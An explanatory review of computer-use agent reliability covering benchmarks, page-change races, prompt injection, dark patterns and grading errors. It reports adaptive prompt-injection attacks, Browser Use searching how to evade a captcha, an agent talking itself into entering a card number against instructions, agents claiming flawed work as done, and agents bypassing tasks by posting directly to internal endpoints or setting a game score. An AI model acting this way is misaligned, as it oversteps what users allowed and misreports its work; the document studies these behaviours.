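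Kimi-VL, a small open model, completed 63% of its tasks on one version and 4% on another. It did worst with German text and with descriptions written to mislead it, so appearance explains only part of the difference. UI-TARS, which sees only screenshots, did worse with the dark theme and got stuck in loops nearly twice as often. Higher screen resolution usually helped it but hurt it with the dark theme. Other agents had different weaknesses.

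Larger models were steadier on average but still unpredictable on single tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75% depending on the version of the app, and GPT-4o's ranged from zero to 42%. These figures probably rest on about a dozen runs each, so some of the variation is chance. There is better support for the overall pattern that several agents' results varied more than twice as much across versions as across repeated runs on one version. Repeated tests on one version of a site therefore don't show how an agent will do after a redesign.

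*TimeWarp* (2026) explains why live websites are a poor place to study the effect of redesigns. A researcher might have to wait years for a major change, and by then the right answers to the tasks may also have changed. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) examines whether a procedure that an agent learned on the old version of a site still works on the new one.

### When the page changes before the click

A page can also change while the agent's model is still deciding what to do, as in the earlier banner example. *Atomicity for Agents* reports this on the news site Forbes, where an advert can appear over the spot the agent is about to click. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It has long been known in operating systems, where a program may check one file and then open another that somebody has swapped in.

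The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages that they built themselves and five real sites. The pages changed in one of three ways:

- **Layout.** A subscription box appears where the article link was, or a carousel moves on to the next advert.
- **Data.** The user wants a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The agent sees a price of $500, but by the time it presses Buy, the price is $700.
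- **Expiry.** A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it. If the model always thinks for longer than the code lasts, the agent can keep requesting new codes forever.

Seven of the agents failed every case. The other three, Agent-E, Browser Use and the WebVoyager agent, avoided all the layout errors because they click on page elements instead of coordinates. If an agent tells the browser to click the "Continue reading" link, it will either find that link or report a failure. Clicking on elements doesn't help with the ticket, because the Buy button is still the right element in the right place.

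A dishonest site could also exploit the delay by waiting a few seconds after loading and then moving a "Subscribe" button to where the agent is about to click. The page would still look ordinary to a person.

The researchers' defence is to check the page again just before acting. While the model is thinking, the harness records any relevant changes to the page's elements, text or layout. If there are any, it cancels the action and alerts the user; otherwise, it performs the action. The researchers added this check to OpenAI's sample agent and ran all 14 cases ten times. The agent made the mistake in every case without the check and in none with it. The check took less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the period in which a change could go undetected from around ten seconds to 0.13 seconds.

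These results show only that the agent avoided the wrong action, not that it finished the task. An agent that stops when the price changes still hasn't bought a ticket, and a refreshed advert can make it stop unnecessarily. The researchers want browsers to accept conditional actions, such as a click that happens only if the target is unchanged. If the condition failed, the agent would look at the page again and replan.

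They also tried warning the model to be careful about page updates, but this made no measurable difference. The instruction to reload worked for some agents in WAREX because an agent can see an error page and respond to it, whereas a warning can't help a model see a change that happens after its last screenshot.

### Pages designed to mislead

In a prompt injection, someone places text in a page to make an agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. The text might be in a product review, an element that people can't see, or a label for screen readers. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents in much the same form, and nothing firmly separates instructions from information.

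Deceptive design can mislead agents even when it is aimed at people. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) uses the common term "dark patterns" for designs that trick people into doing what benefits the site or an advertiser. A social network might use a pop-up to obtain permissions that its users would otherwise refuse, or a shop might slip an extra service into the basket. These designs seem to work even better on agents than on people. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested dark patterns in 700 tasks and found that they steered agents to the bad outcome more than 70% of the time, compared with 31% for people.

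Kara and colleagues also used their proxy to show agents a pop-up offering a fake prize. GPT-4o clicked to accept it in 97% of the REAL tasks, GPT-OSS in 98% and Qwen2.5-VL in 87%. The button led to an unrelated prank site, and some agents continued their task there. One shopping for a laptop typed "laptop" into the prank site's search box. Agents usually coped with harmless pop-ups that had a close button.

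Newer models are much better at resisting familiar attacks. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, notes that earlier papers reported prompt injection success rates of 42% to 98%, mostly against now-retired models. Saban rebuilt the techniques by hand and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in multi-step web tasks. None of the 140 attacks worked, which puts the true success rate below about 2.6%. Changing the system prompt made no difference, so the resistance seems to come from the models' training. It didn't extend to coding agents, where a different kind of injection succeeded against the same models up to 100% of the time.

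Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker can revise the text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) first tested seven models with fixed injections, which succeeded in only 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, in line with Saban's result. It then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, changing the attack in response to what the agent did. At least one attempt succeeded in 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five models.

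Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. The fixed text worked on GPT-5.5 in 0.49% of tasks, and at that rate, 64 independent attempts would have about a 27% chance of at least one success, well below 65%. The attacker in the test was told when an attempt had worked, which a real attacker might not always find out. But anyone can practice on a publicly available agent before putting the text on a live page.

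The attacks changed what an agent told the user much more often than they changed anything on the site. Against Sonnet 5, they succeeded in 41% of tasks where the attacker wanted a false answer and 8% of those where the attacker wanted a harmful action. Against GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. A user is therefore more likely to get a doctored hotel recommendation than an unwanted booking, though the first can easily lead to the second.

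Newer models aren't always safer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested injections against many kinds of agent, and the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% with GPT-5 and 12.6% with the newer GPT-5.4, but the much smaller GPT-5-Nano had a lower rate than either, at 8.4%. A weak model can look safe because it isn't capable of doing what the attacker wants.

### How a correct click can do harm

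Suppose a student asks an agent to choose courses on a university site, and the form includes a field for a credit card number. The agent finds the field, types the number correctly and presses Submit. The click would pass both a grounding test and a test of form controls. But the student never asked to pay for anything, and whoever runs the page now has the card number.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, use this example to explain one of their more surprising results. They tested six open-source harnesses, each with seven models, against three kinds of attack: harmful requests from users, prompt injection and deceptive design. Some pages contained no injected instruction or deceptive message, only a field or button that the task did not require. Attacks on the SeeAct harness succeeded in 50% of the injection tasks without attack text and 49% of those with it. Phrases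 typical of an attack sometimes made the model more cautious, but an ordinary-looking card field did not.

The researchers also checked whether agents had resisted an attack or were just too weak to carry it out. For every attack, they made a harmless task that required the same operation. If an agent didn't enter the card number but could fill in the same field when properly asked, they counted a successful defence. If it did neither, they left the task out. The table shows how often the two kinds of attack from web pages succeeded. The open-source figures are averages over the seven models.

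| Agent | Prompt injection | Deceptive design |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| Browser Use, with screenshots | 40.6% | 36.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8% | 42.8% |
| Browser Use, text only | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| Agent-E | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14.3% | 25.5% |

The choice of harness mattered a lot even with the same model. With GPT-4o, Agent-E resisted 84% of all the attacks, including harmful requests from users, while Skyvern 2.0 resisted 43%. An agent that is better at operating pages is also better at carrying out an attack, and Skyvern 2.0 was the most capable harness, able to perform the required operation in 85% of tasks, compared with 61% for Agent-E.

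The two commercial agents did better than most of the open-source ones, but they ran on different models, so their harnesses may not be the reason. Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest model among the seven, and newer ones might resist more of these attacks. Saban's results suggest this is true of prompt injection, at least when the attacker uses a fixed text.

Wu and colleagues then checked the logs to see where each successful defence had happened. Hardly any happened at the last stage, when the harness turns the plan into clicks and keystrokes. Harnesses that do this by fixed rules stopped none of the remaining attacks from web pages, and the two that use a language model stopped less than 5%. By then, the attack has become a harmless-looking instruction to fill in a field or press a button, so making the agent click more accurately would not help.

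Defenses at the planning stage are more promising. Agent-E divides its work between several roles, and an instruction from a malicious page can pass from one to the next until it looks like part of the plan. Also giving the planner the user's original request raised the share of attacks Agent-E stopped from 19% to 44%. Skyvern 1.0 already repeated the user's goal to its model, and removing those reminders lowered the share of attacks it stopped from 71% to 54%.

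Filtering what the model sees may also help, though the evidence is weaker. Agent-E normally gives the model only the parts of a page that seem relevant. When it passed on everything, the share of attacks stopped at that stage fell from 57% to 51%, but in a sample of 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

An agent can also stop following an instruction in its prompt as a task goes on. In one task, Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. Its instructions said not to provide sensitive information, and at first it left the field blank. It submitted the form successfully but didn't detect this, so it started again. Over several rounds, it described the field as unsafe, then as irrelevant, and finally as necessary for the application, and it entered the number. A fixed rule in the harness against entering card numbers outside a purchase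 would still have blocked that last attempt.

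## How is reliability measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 booking tasks. The first always completes the same 60 and fails the other 40, while the second has a 60% chance on every task. One attempt per task gives both the same score. If each agent attempts every task three times, the first succeeds all three times on 60 tasks, but the second does so on only about 22 (100 × 0.6³). A user could learn which bookings the first agent can handle, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

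### At least once, or every time

Two measures tell such agents apart by using repeated attempts at a task. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Researchers first used it for programming, where tests can identify a successful attempt. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer service, where an agent has to get the refund right for every customer.

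If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$. Take an agent that books the right hotel in 8 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to pick three of those runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimated chance of three successes in a row is 56/120, or about 47%. With only two failures, no group of three can consist entirely of failures, so the estimate for at least one success is 100%. That doesn't mean three tries are always enough, since a longer series of runs could include a third failure.

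Researchers calculate these figures for each task and then average them across the benchmark. Cubing the overall score instead would give 22% for both agents in the first example, although the correct figure for the first agent is 60%.

A simpler estimate of pass^k, $(c/n)^k$, is too high on average when there are few runs. If an agent succeeds half the time, its true chance of three successes in a row is 12.5%, but with three runs per task this formula gives an average of 25%. With 20 runs, the number used for each of the 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the average falls to about 14%.

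On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time but completed fewer than 25% of the tasks eight times in a row. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have managed eight in a row on only 2%. So it could do some tasks almost every time and many others only sometimes.

Newer models can show the same gap. On one group of 48 data-analysis tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash completed 54% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times. GPT-6 Astra had no gap on another group, meaning it completed each task either every time or never.

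Both estimates assume that the attempts start from the same state, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If the first run books the last room, the second can't succeed however good the agent is. High reliability also takes many runs to establish. An agent that succeeds in ten runs out of ten could still have a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of 99% reliability on one task, it would need about 300 runs without a failure, which is hard to arrange on a live booking site.

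### Princeton's twelve measures

An agent can also be unreliable in ways that pass^k doesn't capture, such as failing when a user rewords a request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) turns four concerns from fields such as aviation and nuclear power into twelve measures. The Princeton team released the paper in February and later published a corrected version with newer models. It covers 15 models, each run five times on every task.

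| Dimension | What the team measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Agents choose similar kinds of action but vary the order, and outcomes still differ between runs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool errors, new data formats or reworded requests | Errors and formats do little harm, but rewording hurts some models |
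| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Newer models judge their average success better, but often can't tell which tasks they failed |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the result is | Newer models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common violation |

To calculate outcome consistency, the team takes the share $p$ of a task's runs that succeeded, gives the task a score of $(2p-1)^2$, and averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if four of the five succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The February version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, until four readers reported the mistake.

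Outcome consistency, like the reliability measure in OpenApps, gives a high score to an agent that fails every time. On the leaderboard in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents completes only 16.7% of its tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. With five runs, the measure also slightly overstates how consistent agents are. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each task would score 0.2 on average instead of zero.

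The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous mistake. They conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Across the leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

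However, the two scales aren't directly comparable. Even weak agents score at least 0.84 for robustness, which leaves the overall score little room to rise. The lowest-scoring agent falls 0.31 short of perfect reliability and the highest-scoring falls 0.13 short, which is a fairly large difference. The conclusion has better support on GAIA, one of the two benchmarks, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

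The good results for tool errors are also surprising given WAREX's results, where network errors ended many of GPT-4o's runs. Princeton's test was much gentler. It put faults into 20% of tool calls, but according to the published outline of its code, the test software retries each faulty call up to three times, with each retry more likely to succeed than the last. By that outline, the agent would have to handle a fault in only about 2% of calls.

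Neither benchmark requires agents to do much on web pages. The 165 GAIA questions the team used may require an agent to browse websites, run code or read files, but only the short final answer is scored. In the τ-bench tasks, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings by calling functions, without seeing a web page. The results therefore measure how consistently models make decisions. An agent that also has to operate a web page, for example by picking a date from a calendar, has more ways to get a different result each time.

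The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, date from April and May 2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

Both benchmarks also had faults. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file stored with the question, and in many cases they went directly to an online copy of the test. The team blocked access to both before running the final version.

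### How Operator scored both 87% and 68.6%

OpenAI reported that Operator completed 87% of WebVoyager's tasks on live websites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) found that Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks in a revised version of the test.

An initial review of all 643 original tasks found that different teams were in effect running different tests. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed, and each team chooses its own replacements. These choices can affect difficulty, since booking a hotel stay eight months away requires more clicks through a calendar than booking one next week. The original test also lets an agent leave the intended site, so if it can't find a lasagne recipe on a recipe site, it can try a search engine.

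Some teams made the test easier. Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues considered many of them merely difficult. Skyvern changed a task from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars. Browser Use also rechecked by hand only the attempts that its automatic grader had marked as failed or left undecided, so its corrections could only raise the score. OpenAI removed some tasks too, but didn't disclose how many or how it graded the rest.

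The revised test has 535 tasks. Each task names the site the agent must use, and a script sets any dates in the task a fixed number of days ahead. An agent may retry only after an outside problem, such as an outage. Two people judge each attempt, and they agreed on 95.9% of attempts.

With that many tasks, an 18-point gap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI overstated its result by 18 points. Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks, such as looking up the 100-metre world record, with harder ones, so they would expect the same agent to score lower. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent, Agent-E. The comparison is better evidence that WebVoyager scores from different companies can't be ranked against each other.

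*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that anyone claiming a system is reliable needs to define failure, state the conditions the claim covers and give evidence from those conditions. If a developer changes the model, the prompt or the tools, the old evidence may no longer apply. By this standard, neither the 87% score nor the 68.6% score shows how reliable Operator would be for a particular user. Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. Each site had 35 tasks, so the true rate on Booking.com could plausibly be from about 20% to 50%.

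### Checks that reject correct answers

Human judging is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use programmed rules, which can also be wrong. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks. The benchmarks' rules passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. For example, one WebArena task is to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence fails, because the rule accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

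The rules also counted some failures as successes. The experts agreed with only 83.8% of the successes the rules counted. Together, these two figures mean that the rules counted about two thirds as many successes as the experts did (0.559/0.838). The table shows the success rates on WebArena as judged by the experts, the rules and GPT-4o.

| Model | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
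| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The errors affect some models more than others. The rules lower Claude's score by 24 points and Qwen's by only four, and they rank Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. When GPT-4o was the judge, it scored all four models too high. None of the 12 language-model judges did much better, because at least 30% of the attempts each one passed had failed. They often accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. One judge credited an agent with buying cereal that it had only put in the basket.

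Repeating the runs doesn't correct a faulty scoring rule. If an agent always finds the right park but answers in a sentence, the rule will fail it every time, and the agent will seem unable to do the task. If a checker instead rejects 10% of correct attempts at random, a perfect agent will pass three times in a row only 73% of the time.

Later benchmarks have similar problems. In *Veritas* (2026), a language model searched for loopholes in the checking programs of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional computer work, and the researchers confirmed each one by running an example. In 27 of 82 tasks, the program accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. This doesn't show how often such errors change a real agent's score. *VeriCUA* (2026) examined actual attempts, and its checker disagreed with the official result on 81 of 814, though the checker can also be wrong. Checking what a site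 recorded, as WebPageBench does, at least avoids disputes over wording.

### Looking again at 150 failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Fifty-seven came from OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and the other 93 were web attempts from the collection Lù and colleagues published. Two language models reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

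The reviewers overturned 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%. In 16 cases the agent had done the task correctly, and in seven the task was impossible. For instance, one OSWorld task was a question about the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery.

This seems much lower than the share of successes that the rules missed in AgentRewardBench, but it is a share of the attempts marked as failures rather than of all successes. Suppose experts judge 30 of 100 attempts successful. Rules with AgentRewardBench's error rates would recognise 17 of those successes, miss the other 13 and wrongly pass about three failures. They would mark about 80 attempts as failures, and the 13 missed successes would make up about 16% of those.

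Grading errors matter more as agents improve. If five tasks in a hundred are always wrongly marked as failed, they make up a tenth of the recorded failures of an agent that scores 50%, but half of those of an agent that scores 90%. A developer studying the better agent's failures could spend much of the time on problems the agent doesn't have.

For the 122 genuine failures, the reviewers looked for the earliest mistake that made the attempt fail.

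| Type of mistake | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking: repeated an action that had no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Checking: stopped too soon or missed an error | 12 | 9.8% |
| Planning: ignored part of the request, got stuck or relied on a feature that didn't exist | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution: chose the wrong control or point | 9 | 7.4% |
| Execution: gave a wrong input or lost track of earlier information | 8 | 6.6% |
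| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

Checking accounts for 39.3% of the failures, planning for 35.2% and execution for 13.9%. This is evidence that bad clicking is not the main reason agents fail. Clicking with perfect accuracy would have prevented the decisive mistake in only nine of the 122 failures.

The largest category is less clear. In one attempt on WorkArena, a test built on business software, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The reviewers counted this as a failure to check, because the agent should have noticed that nothing was happening. But either the click or the search before it had probably also failed. In ComponentBench, Guan and colleagues treated such loops as a symptom of other failures, because the loops followed every kind of failed operation. If all 36 repeating attempts began with a failed basic action, such failures contributed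 to 53 of the 122 failed attempts, or 43%.

Other categories overlap too. In this audit, ignoring a price limit is a planning mistake, whereas Xue and colleagues put wrong or missing filters in a separate category. The claim about basic actions is therefore better supported if a basic action includes confirming that it worked, and the evidence against it is strongest if the term means only clicking the right spot.

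The audit is too small to give precise figures for single benchmarks. Reviewers overturned five of 23 verdicts on WebArena, so the true rate could be from 10% to 42%. They overturned none of the 24 on WorkArena, but the true rate there could be as high as 14%. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, one reviewer found 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and another found 20.2% wrong. The two language models usually agreed on whether an agent had failed, but agreed much less often on why it had failed.

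The audit covers only recorded failures, so it can't show how many recorded successes were wrong, or whether the benchmarks' overall scores are too high or too low. The web attempts come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models from the same period, and newer models may fail for different reasons.

The causes of failure also don't show how many more tasks agents would complete if they clicked more accurately. An agent that clicks the right button may still ignore the price limit, and a task that failed because of a bad plan might have failed on a later click even with a good one. The MiniWeb experiment is better evidence on this question because Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a model on the basic actions and then counted completed tasks, though they used only one small model.

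## How far has reliability improved since 2025?

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail a short task because of a bad click. Under strict grading, they still fail about half of long or open-ended tasks, mostly because they misread pages, forget requirements or claim more than they found. In 2025, when leading agents could get stuck on a pop-up, both results would have seemed optimistic.

### Reading and changing data in 2025

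Skyvern's *Web Bench* describes one of the largest tests of that period, with 5,750 tasks on 452 of the world's most visited websites. Skyvern makes a browser agent. It built the test with another start-up, Halluminate, because the usual test, WebVoyager, covers only 15 sites and most of its tasks involve finding information. Web Bench separates reading tasks, such as looking up a fact, from writing tasks, such as filling in a form, logging in or downloading a file.

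Agents did better at reading and much worse at writing than Skyvern expected. Anthropic's agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, led on reading and overall, while Skyvern's agent led on writing. People checked every result, which cost about $3,000 per agent. But Skyvern ran some of its rivals in its own browser software, so its first place on writing deserves some caution.

On reading tasks, agents got lost, failed to close pop-ups or extracted the wrong information. On writing tasks, they often couldn't find the right element, such as a coupon button, or they reported success too early. For example, an agent might press Submit and assume the form had gone through when a captcha (a puzzle meant to stop bots) had appeared instead. Browser Use responded to one kind of captcha by searching Google for how to evade it. Sometimes the site blocked the browser or refused the login.

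Web agents improved first on the simplest tasks. The Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, reports in *From Simple to Impossible How Task Complexity Limits AI Research Assistants* (2025) that Claude's failure rate on the study's easiest task fell from 76% to 4% within a year. Agents still couldn't reliably complete data-gathering jobs that take a person less than a minute, and more specific instructions made little difference. They struggled with tasks that required several years of data or some analysis.

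### Short tasks today

The best score on Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks rose from Operator's 61.3% in early 2025 to 97.0% in July 2026. OpenAI reports only speed for GPT-6 Astra on a Mind2Web test, where the model with an updated harness finishes tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scores on OSWorld-Verified, the set of short desktop tasks, have also risen. OpenAI reported 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4, according to the news site DevStyler. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) collected the developers' figures for newer models: 78.7% for GPT-5.5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5. The human reference score is 72.4%.

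Agents may have little room left to improve on this test. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* reports serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, including wrong answer keys and checks that are too strict or too lax. A reader commenting below the article describes another problem, that an agent can solve about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, without using the graphical interface.

A single high score also doesn't show whether an agent would pass the same tasks again. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld. The average score was 90.8%, give or take 1.8 points. If every task had the same 90.8% chance of success, the average would typically vary by about four points between runs. The smaller variation suggests that most tasks ended the same way each time. But partial credit also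 reduces variation, and five runs are few, so this is only a hint. The result is still more encouraging than Princeton's finding that models up to May 2026 had gained much more in accuracy than in reliability.

Weaker models still struggle with basic actions. At its low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% on the same 50 tasks. It kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations instead of typing it. At the medium setting it scored 57.6%, needed 32.5 model calls per task instead of 56, and finished in a little over half the time.

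Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from better harnesses. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote a program that compares the clicks and keystrokes an agent sends with those the computer receives, and it exposed several errors in widely used tools. Such errors can unfairly lower a model's score, as can the misplaced clicks that Han found.

### Office work from screenshots

The best evidence about clicking comes from a December 2026 study by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company wrote 52 tasks for the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. In a simplified example, the agent gets a spreadsheet of office supplies and must fill in the total for June. It clicks cell C5, types 200 and presses Enter. A program then opens the saved file and checks that C5 contains 200 and that the other cells are unchanged.

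The agents worked from screenshots alone, without an accessibility tree or any text from the document. Reading the page's code would have helped little, because Office draws much of its interface as a picture. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, and an agent could send several actions in one turn.

| Model | All 52 tasks | Without the two line-following tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% |
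| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 99.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 99.5% |

These scores are averages that include partial credit, so a score of 98% doesn't mean that an agent completed 98% of the tasks perfectly. Most of the lost points came from two tasks that require the agent to follow a drawn line. These tasks make up about 4% of the test, and Opus 5.5 lost points only on them, so it must have lost roughly half their credit.

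Artificial Analysis also examined why seven models lost points. Five of them (Opus 5.5, Terra, Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and the low-cost Claude Haiku 5.5) lost none to clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen accounted for between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. For example, an agent that misreads a 3 as an 8 can click the right cell and save the file, but still enter the wrong number.

The five models may still have misclicked. The program checks only the saved file, so a wrong click doesn't affect the result if the agent notices and corrects it. That is usually good enough for a user, but not if the wrong click sent a payment.

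The agents were much worse at judging their own work. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without naming any limitation. Running the task again often wouldn't have helped, because many of the points some models lost were on items they got wrong every time.

Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder, for example by removing shortcuts and adding more of whatever had caused agents to fail. It found no fair task that showed a difference in how well the top models used the browser, and concluded that this kind of office work is "solved".

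The agents in this study had 15 browser actions, including single, double and right clicks, but no drag. The study therefore can't show whether they could resize a column by its edge or move a slider, which were among the hardest operations in ComponentBench. All the tasks also use one well-known family of programs, whereas a web agent may have to use a different calendar on every hotel site.

Editing a file by clicking also costs more than editing it with code, even when the agent clicks well. When Artificial Analysis gave the models the same files and let them write code instead of using the browser, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher. Each attempt cost about half as much for Astra, Sol and Terra ($0.087 instead of $0.17 for Terra), and about a third as much for Opus 5.5 ($0.94 instead of $2.90). On a separate set of long banking tasks, using code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra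 and 90% for Luna. Agents can save money this way only when they have access to the underlying file, which they usually don't when booking a hotel.

### Tasks that take a person hours

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld.

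In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old web portal. It must follow a PDF guide, find the right amount on messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank's website, and look up an employee detail in an earlier report. The documents contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the agent needs to do.

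Each task has about 27 checks on average, and an agent completes the task only if it passes them all. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the June 2026 paper, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% of the available credit. It therefore earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed.

Length alone could explain most of the drop from the original OSWorld. Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. If a long task is like 10.6 of those in a row (318 divided by 30), the formula for independent errors gives

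$$0.835^{10.6} \approx 0.15.$$

The measured 20.6% is slightly better than the formula predicts. An agent could therefore fail four out of five long tasks without being any worse at each step. The agreement is partly luck, because the new tasks are also harder in other ways, and the formula doesn't show which mistakes add up.

According to the researchers, most failures had causes other than clicking mistakes. Agents carried out single actions well but forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. On the longest tasks, almost no attempts succeeded completely, although many earned a lot of partial credit.

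Newer models score much higher. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% for its largest model. In September, Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, with 77.9% of the credit, according to Vellum, a software vendor that reviewed the results. OpenAI notes that the results in Anthropic's system card for this model came from modified tasks and grading, so some of the rise may come from changes to the test.

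Developers now mostly publish partial-credit scores on a subset of tasks that don't need the internet. The table combines scores from OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in November.

| Model | OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's table | OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic's table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | – |
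| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 81.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scores nearly seven points higher in the second column than in the first, so readers can't compare models across the columns. On another selection of 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Aggarwal and colleagues found that the same model earned 76.9% of the available credit. It took about 21 minutes per task on average, compared with 1.6 hours per task for a person on the full set.

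### Agents that bypass the page

An agent can complete an OSWorld 2.0 task without operating the website as a person would. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) gives several examples. When GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite, it read the site's code, found the internal address where the page sends reservations, and sent one there directly. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus bought a train ticket in much the same way. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game but tried to set its score to 150 directly.

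Steelman Labs concludes that agents bypassed most of the tasks instead of solving them as intended. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) notes that the main official results typically come from agents limited to ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, whereas the agent it describes can also run commands directly. Limiting agents to mouse and keyboard actions doesn't prevent such shortcuts. In the game task, Opus 4.7 used its ordinary typing action to enter a command that searched the site's code.

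Steelman Labs argues that agents do this because models can't use interfaces as well as people do, so they spend enormous effort avoiding clicks when clicking would have taken less. The start-up is developing a separate model to control the mouse and keyboard, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. The office study is evidence against it, at least for editing files, because models that lost no points to clicking were still cheaper and slightly more accurate when they used code. An agent may therefore choose a shortcut because it works better.

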